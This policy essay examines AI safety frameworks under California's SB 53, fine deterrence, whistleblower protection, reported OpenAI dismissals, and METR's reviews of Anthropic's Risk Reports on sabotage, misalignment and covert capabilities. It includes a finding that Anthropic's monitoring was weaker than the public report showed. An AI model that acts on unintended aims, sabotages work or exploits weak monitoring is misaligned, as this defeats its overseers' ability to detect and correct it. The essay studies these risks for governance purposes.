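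The Midas Project, the watchdog group that later accused OpenAI of breaching SB 53, considers Anthropic's new framework a way of avoiding commitments. Gallagher, writing for the group, calls it significantly thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy because it defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. In Gallagher's view, this leaves the detailed promises voluntary and the binding ones "vague and discretionary". Gallagher thinks an auditor would probably find Anthropic in compliance, because the company designed the framework to be easy to follow.

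Anthropic explains the split differently. It says the compliance framework exists to satisfy SB 53 and other regulations, while the Responsible Scaling Policy sets out what the company thinks best practice should be, "even when that goes beyond or otherwise differs from" what regulators require. Anthropic also says much of the framework grew out of practices the company had followed for years. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control, and describes how the company protects model weights and responds to incidents.

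These accounts are compatible. A company that wants to promise more than the law requires, without being liable for the extra, would write two documents like these. The same company described its handling of similar risks in both documents at about the same time, with the same scientific knowledge and competitors, so none of those factors can easily explain why the binding text is thinner. In December 2025 the voluntary policy still included the promise to pause.

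Practical reasons could explain part of the difference, though. SB 53 requires a published justification for every material change to the legal framework, and Anthropic revises its own policy often. A short, general legal document needs fewer amendments. Anthropic also wanted one text to serve several regulators, which tends to favour general language.

Keeping the Responsible Scaling Policy separate may not fully shield it from SB 53, which bans misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, wherever the company makes them. If Anthropic said it had followed its voluntary policy, knowing that it hadn't, the attorney general could presumably sue over the statement. A lawyer might also argue that the policy fits the law's broad definition of a framework, whatever Anthropic calls it. Breaking a voluntary promise seems much less legally risky if the company doesn't misrepresent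 what it did.

Liability doesn't explain every commitment that became vaguer around this time. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, that promise had been in the voluntary document for the two months since SB 53 took effect, so fear of fines is a poor explanation. Competition is a better one, as is the pressure that Williams and Freund describe not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic also gave a scientific reason in the rewritten policy, saying that it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" about which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards the model will then need.

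The evidence from other companies is mixed. OpenAI, like Anthropic, now has a separate framework for legal purposes, and that framework's most exact figures, 50 deaths and $1 billion of damage, match the law's definition of catastrophic risk. But xAI kept its numerical limit on dishonesty in the framework it published two days before SB 53 took effect, and dropped the limit only later. If liability alone drove the wording, xAI's lawyers would have removed the limit from that version, which was about to become enforceable.

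### What a fine costs compared with a delay

Gallagher compares SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million with Anthropic's revenue, which was reportedly nearing $20 billion a year in early 2026 and has grown a great deal since. Even at that earlier rate, Anthropic took in $1 million about every 26 minutes.

Delaying a release is far more expensive. In November 2026 Anthropic held back a model for six weeks. If a delay of that length cost a company with $20 billion in revenue just 5 per cent of its sales over the period, it would lose about $115 million:

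$20 billion × (42 ÷ 365) × 0.05 ≈ $115 million.

The 5 per cent is a guess, and the real loss could be much higher if customers moved to a rival for good. But even a 5 per cent loss equals 115 maximum fines. The attorney general might count several violations in one release, but probably not a hundred.

The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, which would be $600 million for the same company. Whether that deters a breach depends heavily on the wording of the clause. Under the earlier deterrence formula, if the clause were precise and the results published, the fine would deter breaches worth up to $456 million to the company, well above the cost of the delay. Under the vague clause, it would deter only breaches worth up to $60 million, and the company would be better off financially if it released the model.

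But large fines also give companies a strong reason to choose vague wording if they can write their own commitments. In the earlier example, raising the fine from $1 million to $600 million raises the expected cost of the precise clause from $51,000 a year to about $31 million. Higher fines therefore work best alongside rules about what a framework must contain.

In a June policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) cautiously recommends penalties that rise with a company's global revenue and with repeated violations, and a requirement that companies certify each year that they have followed their frameworks. The proposal lists penalties for failing to test models, publish a framework or report incidents, and for misrepresenting compliance, but not for breaking the framework itself. A company might therefore pay nothing if it broke a promise and admitted it.

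### Minimum content

The usual remedy is for someone other than the company to decide part of what the framework contains. Anthropic's modest version would require a framework to identify the models it covers, describe the tests and safeguards for each type of risk, name the officer responsible for it and explain how the company can change it. Naming the models and the officer would settle some arguments about scope and responsibility. But a company could meet all four requirements without committing to any particular action when a model becomes dangerous.

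California may go further. In November 2026 the state's Government Operations Agency recommended that "The state, not companies themselves" should set baseline standards for all AI companies, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). It also proposed independent testing throughout a model's development and a power to order an emergency shutdown. The legislature would have to turn these recommendations into law. If it did, a company could no longer lower its legal risk just by promising less, since the baseline would apply whatever the company wrote.

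Gallagher prefers to have specialists draft the rules, as in American accounting, where a private nonprofit, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, writes the rules instead of the companies that must follow them, and a federal regulator supervises it. Using specialists would remove the worst conflict of interest, but accounting rule-makers have been slow to close loopholes. Companies designed leases to fall just short of the numerical tests in the rules for about forty years before rule-makers changed those tests. Specialists writing rules for AI would have to respond much faster.

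There is a serious case for leaving the content open. Gallagher reports the policy analyst Dean Ball's view that the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, and concedes that they probably shouldn't write the technical ones. In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey likewise argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point when the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. The history of company frameworks supports this case. Anthropic had to replace some of its named tests within a year, and if California had written xAI's limit on dishonesty into law, it would now be enforcing a poor test of whether people could lose control of a model.

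Flexible laws are also easier to pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and international rules, finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while more modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. Insisting on detailed content in 2025 might have left California with no enforceable frameworks.

SB 53 follows the approach of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047 and which summed up its principles as "trust but verify". Ziosi and colleagues defend that approach in their November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment. They argue that governments could entrench bad policies if they act too early and leave society exposed if they act too late. SB 53 eases this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. They also say that early choices, including how detailed frameworks should be, will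 shape how California manages risk for years. The level of detail matters for verification because a government body can verify a company's claims only if they are definite.

A law can require definite promises without setting the thresholds itself. It could require companies to state the trigger, test, scope, response and deadline for every threshold in their frameworks, but let them decide what those are. The clause removed from SB 1047 would have done roughly this. A company could still choose a lenient threshold, but readers could see that it was lenient and compare it with others. This would answer most of Ball's and Bailey's objection, since no legislator would have to pick a benchmark. It wouldn't fully answer Anthropic's, because a company that doesn't know which test will reveal a danger would still have to name one, and would probably choose one that its models were unlikely to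 fail. The requirement would do the least harm if it were strictest about scope, deadlines and publication, which companies can specify now, and allowed a threshold described in words where the science is unsettled, provided the company explained why.

Rules about changing a framework may matter as much as rules about its content. SB 53 gives a company 30 days to publish a material change and a justification for it. The text doesn't require the company to wait before relying on the change, so it could apparently weaken a threshold, release a model the next day and publish its justification weeks later. Outsiders would at least learn what had changed, and a dishonest justification could break the ban on misleading statements. But the change stands whether or not anyone accepts the justification. If the law instead required a company to publish a change 60 days before relying on it, with an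 exception for changes that make the framework stricter, the company could no longer weaken a promise to quickly release a model that the old wording would have blocked.

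## Employees, auditors and evaluators with inside access

A rule has to be more exact when whoever checks it can see less. A speed camera records only a car's speed, so the police can use it to enforce only a numerical limit. A driving examiner, who sits beside the driver for half an hour, can apply a standard and fail someone for driving carelessly.

Premise 5 of the argument for precise AI safety rules is that no better means gives the same assurance. Inside access is the most obvious alternative. If someone other than the company's leaders can read the test results, the logs and the internal arguments, a promise to keep risk "low" might be as credible as an exact threshold. But outsiders would still have to trust that person's judgment that the risk is low, whereas they could compare a published measurement with an exact threshold themselves.

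### What an exact clause gives an employee

Suppose a framework forbids the company to sell any model that scores above 80 per cent on a certain biology test unless it has a particular safeguard. A tester who records a score of 84 and then sees the model go on sale without the safeguard can point to the breach without disputing anyone's judgement. If the framework instead allows the release of models whose risks are "acceptable", the tester has to argue that the managers who approved the release were wrong. The managers are more senior and may have seen evidence that the tester hasn't.

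Precise wording makes the tester's report easier to believe, and under California's SB 53 it also gives the tester better legal protection. A developer may not punish certain employees for reporting a problem to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to deal with it. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company is creating a "specific and substantial danger" to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that it has violated SB 53. Since large developers must follow their own frameworks, breaking a clause of the framework violates the law. Under the precise clause, the tester could show reasonable cause with little more than a score of 84 and a release date. Under the vague clause, the tester would probably have to show reasonable cause to believe that the model was dangerous, which is much harder.

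The law's whistleblower protection has gaps that better wording in a framework can't fill. It covers only employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so it may not help an engineer who comes across a worrying result by chance. It also doesn't cover disclosures to journalists or outside evaluators. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous way to report problems internally, with monthly updates on what the company is doing about them. OpenAI and Anthropic have also published whistleblowing policies. A company's policy can go further than the law, for example by protecting staff who speak to an evaluator the company has invited in, but the company interprets the policy and can change it.

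### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), a summary of the press coverage. The company did not say what the information was.

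Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) reports that the three denied wrongdoing a week later in an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees, including the Safety Advisory Group. They wrote that communications about the dismissals had made their former colleagues "afraid to speak".

ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives the researchers' and OpenAI's accounts of the firings. Korbak reported being told that the firing was over how Korbak had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the July break-in at Hugging Face. Korbak replied that "talking to METR" was part of the job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring and, according to the letter, had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.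 Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI responded that the three had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what OpenAI's policies allowed. The case therefore doesn't settle whether OpenAI punishes people for reporting broken safety promises. It is also little evidence about the value of precise thresholds, because neither account depends on whether OpenAI broke a clause of its safety framework.

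The case shows how easily a company can end an employee's access. Whoever is right, three people who could see OpenAI's internal evidence no longer can. Even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, they could discourage cautious staff who are unsure which conversations with METR could get them fired.

An exact rule would be useful here, but it would govern communication, not dangerous capabilities. A company could list what staff may tell an evaluator without asking permission, and name the person who decides about everything else. OpenAI describes its policies as clear, but if Korbak's account is accurate, at least one person whose job included talking to METR understood them differently.

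### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Outside evaluators can criticise a company without the career risk that employees face. Anthropic has relied on them more since it dropped its promise to pause, partly because its tests could no longer show whether a model was dangerous. In its Risk Reports, Anthropic now argues that its models are safe enough, and evaluators can examine that argument.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses eight claims to support its assessment of misalignment, the danger that models will act on aims their developers didn't intend. They include the claims that models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities" and that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". These judgements have no fixed cut-offs, so a reader who disagrees can't point to a number that Anthropic has exceeded. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment,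 but Claude is Anthropic's own model, so its review is hardly an independent check.

Anthropic's policy requires outside review only in some circumstances, such as when a report has significant redactions and a model has crossed the threshold for automated research. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors, can also request a review, but had not done so by August, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). METR has nevertheless reviewed several reports by agreement with the company.

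For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts, answered written questions and let METR interview staff. METR agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low.

A review that METR published in May 2026 was more critical. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. Its evidence included an internal survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) found that the survey had too few respondents and that its questions were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests. It expected Anthropic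 to revise the public report.

METR could report that Anthropic was probably right but had argued its case badly. Someone checking a bright line could have reported only whether the model had crossed it, which is less useful to anyone deciding how far to trust the next report.

| Review | Subject | What METR saw | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage | Unredacted drafts, written answers, staff interviews | Risk very low |
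| May 2026 | Automated research | Risk Report and other unpublished material | Risk very low, but Anthropic's evidence inadequate |
| October 2026 | Misalignment | Internal Risk Report only | Risk low, mainly because capabilities were limited |
| November 2026 | Automated research | Internal Risk Report and extensive other data | Risk low, but threshold plausibly crossed |

### METR's misalignment review

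The October review is the clearest example of an evaluator applying a standard. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, considered Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. They called the review "relatively lightweight" and based it solely on the internal version of the report.

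Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but they attributed the low risk mainly to the limits of what the models could do, not to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

METR's reason for agreeing with Anthropic matters as much as its conclusion. A company's models may stay safe as they improve if good safeguards are what make them safe, but if they are safe because they aren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, each new model weakens the assurance.

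Access to the internal report also changed what METR concluded. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An equally careful outsider who read only the public version would have been too optimistic. This is good evidence for inside access, since no rewording of Anthropic's policy would have made those examples public.

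However, the verdict was much less decisive than a broken threshold would have been. A heading in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) summarizes it as METR questioning the methodology but affirming that risk is low, so Anthropic and its critics can each quote the half that suits them. METR also didn't find that Anthropic had broken a promise, because Anthropic hadn't promised to satisfy METR. If METR had called the risk high, the disagreement would have embarrassed Anthropic, but nothing in the review itself would have obliged Anthropic to stop.

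### Trusting the evaluator

An evaluator's verdict restrains a company only if other people believe it. The earlier deterrence formula can include this. Suppose an evaluator has a 95 per cent chance of seeing the evidence of a breach, an 80 per cent chance of then calling it a breach, and a 5 per cent chance of wrongly accusing a company that kept its promise. If a share t of the audience believes the evaluator, and the penalty is proportional to that share, with a maximum of 100, the promise deters gains up to

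100 × t × (0.95 × 0.80 − 0.05) = 71t.

If half the audience believes the evaluator, a vague promise deters breaches worth up to about 36, compared with 76 for a precise clause with published results and 4 for a precise clause with unpublished ones. Making the clause precise, so that the evaluator recognises 95 per cent of the breaches it sees, raises the figure to 43. Keeping the clause vague but persuading 70 per cent of the audience to trust the evaluator raises it to 50. A friendly evaluator who acknowledges only one breach in five deters breaches worth only up to 7. On these invented figures, the evaluator's independence matters more than the wording of the clause.

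Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it isn't independent, has too few staff, and has no authority over Anthropic that the company can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it were held to accountants' independence standards.

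Gyges was responding to a pledge by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to embed outside evaluators in the company. Amodei cited banking as a precedent, where regulators sometimes place supervisors alongside a bank's employees. But METR's access depends on Anthropic's consent, whereas a bank can't remove its supervisors.

The charge that METR is too close to Anthropic is harder to assess. Friendships may soften a reviewer's judgement in ways outsiders can't see. But METR has called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, and found it plausible that the company's models had crossed a threshold Anthropic said they hadn't. A captive reviewer would have had little reason to publish either finding. All four reviews in the table agreed that the risk was low, though, so they don't show how METR or Anthropic would behave if a reviewer concluded that it was high. A company that expected such a verdict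 could decline the next review or look for a more sympathetic evaluator.

Anthropic has been giving METR more access and more freedom to publish. In September, METR (2026) assessed the research abilities of Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. METR worked without pay and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It could also test the model for ten working days. Anthropic then had a chance to edit METR's summary. For the October misalignment review, Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any of the text, but did neither.

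On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access" (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Akinai (2026), writing for the Japanese outlet Nihon Jiji Shimbun, reports that the team's six members have much the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors and that Anthropic can't veto the team's risk analysis. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate. It says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of that information would help attackers or reveal trade secrets, so it wants evaluators to see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions.

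Greater access has come with heavier redaction. In METR's November study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed which kinds of important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Disclosing the redactions is more honest than hiding them, but readers still have to trust METR's account of what the missing evidence showed.

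Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, thinks evaluators should ask for as little of this trust as possible. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that they should publish as much evidence as they can, so that other scientists can form their own views. If evaluators publish only a verdict, outsiders will struggle to tell a rigorous one from one that is too friendly to the company. Publishing evidence also lets companies learn from each other's safety methods, which they find hard to share privately.

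An evaluator with access to several companies can make up for some of the missing thresholds by comparing the companies with each other. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning, and shared unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI. METR might be unable to define "adequate monitoring" in advance and still notice if one company monitored its models far less than the other three, but the comparison wouldn't show whether all four monitored too little.

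### What auditors will check

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, agreed with a White House task force that each would hire an outside auditor by the end of the month (Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). They had signed an accord in September that Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes as self-regulatory and focused on independent audits and "robust internal controls".

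*Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company must, by 31 December, form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an auditor to do the same. Companies face no penalty for missing the date. The deadline is precise, so a journalist can ask each company on 1 January who its auditor is, but the auditor's task is much vaguer.

The companies also have to choose their auditors before they know what standards the auditors will apply, because the minimum standards for internal controls aren't due until 31 January. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies' board reviews also have January dates. An accountant can check a company's books against detailed accounting standards, but someone who has to "monitor model safety" without comparable standards is really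 an evaluator, and needs METR's kind of expertise more than an accountant's.

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law in the US to require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). But Illinois, like California, relies on frameworks that companies write for themselves, so an audit of whether a company followed its framework can be no stricter than the framework.

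An expert with inside access can judge how dangerous a model is from the evidence, even if the company's safety rules are vague. Judging whether the company kept its word is harder without precise rules, because an auditor needs a definite commitment to compare with the company's conduct. If a company promises to seek outside testing "where appropriate", even an auditor who had read all its internal documents could hardly find a breach.

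The vaguer a safety standard is, the more it matters who appoints and pays the auditor, because the auditor has more room for bias. An auditor who checks whether a company filed a report within 30 days has little room to be lenient, even if the company is paying. But an auditor deciding whether risk is "low" can be much more lenient, and may want the company's business again next year.

### Exact procedures, open judgements

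A company can combine the two approaches by making the procedure exact and leaving the judgement about risk open. A framework might, for example, contain four promises:

- The company publishes a risk report every 1 March and 1 September, and before it releases any model more capable than those in the last report.
- An evaluator with no shares in the company, whom it can't dismiss for three years, sees everything that the company's own risk team sees.
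- Within 30 days of each report, the evaluator publishes its view of whether the risk is low, what it examined, and the subject of each redaction.
- If the evaluator doesn't agree that the risk is low, the company releases no new model for 60 days, and its board publishes a reply.

Under these promises, the outside evaluator decides what counts as "low", using whatever evidence is most informative at the time, so the company doesn't have to guess in 2026 which test will matter in 2028. A journalist can check the dates, the evaluator's statement, the board's reply and the 60-day wait without seeing any confidential material. The journalist can't check whether the evaluator saw everything, but the evaluator can complain publicly if it knows the company has withheld something.

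Anthropic already has some of this design, including a schedule for reports, named circumstances that require outside review, and evaluators with extensive access, but its policy does not require it to wait if a reviewer disagrees. Mowshowitz recounts that Amodei has defended changes to the policy as necessary for flexibility. These promises would still let the company decide which tests to run and how to interpret them. It would lose the freedom to avoid an unwelcome review, but that freedom is harder to defend on scientific grounds.

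The 60-day wait is both the most useful part of the design and the weakest. It stops a company from publishing a damning review and releasing the model the same afternoon. It also means that a single adverse judgement might cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars, which would shift the pressure that Karnofsky felt inside Anthropic to the evaluator. A three-year appointment would help, but an evaluator that wanted another term would still have a reason to please the company. It would be safer for a regulator to appoint the evaluator and fund it through a levy on all large developers.

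Such a design could still use precise thresholds to trigger extra reviews. If crossing a threshold only brings in an evaluator, a false alarm means some staff time and a few weeks of scrutiny, so the company can set the threshold low. Under Anthropic's threshold for automated research, much seemed to depend on whether progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97 or 2. If a factor of 1.5 had automatically brought in METR, nobody would have needed to settle that question before the review began.
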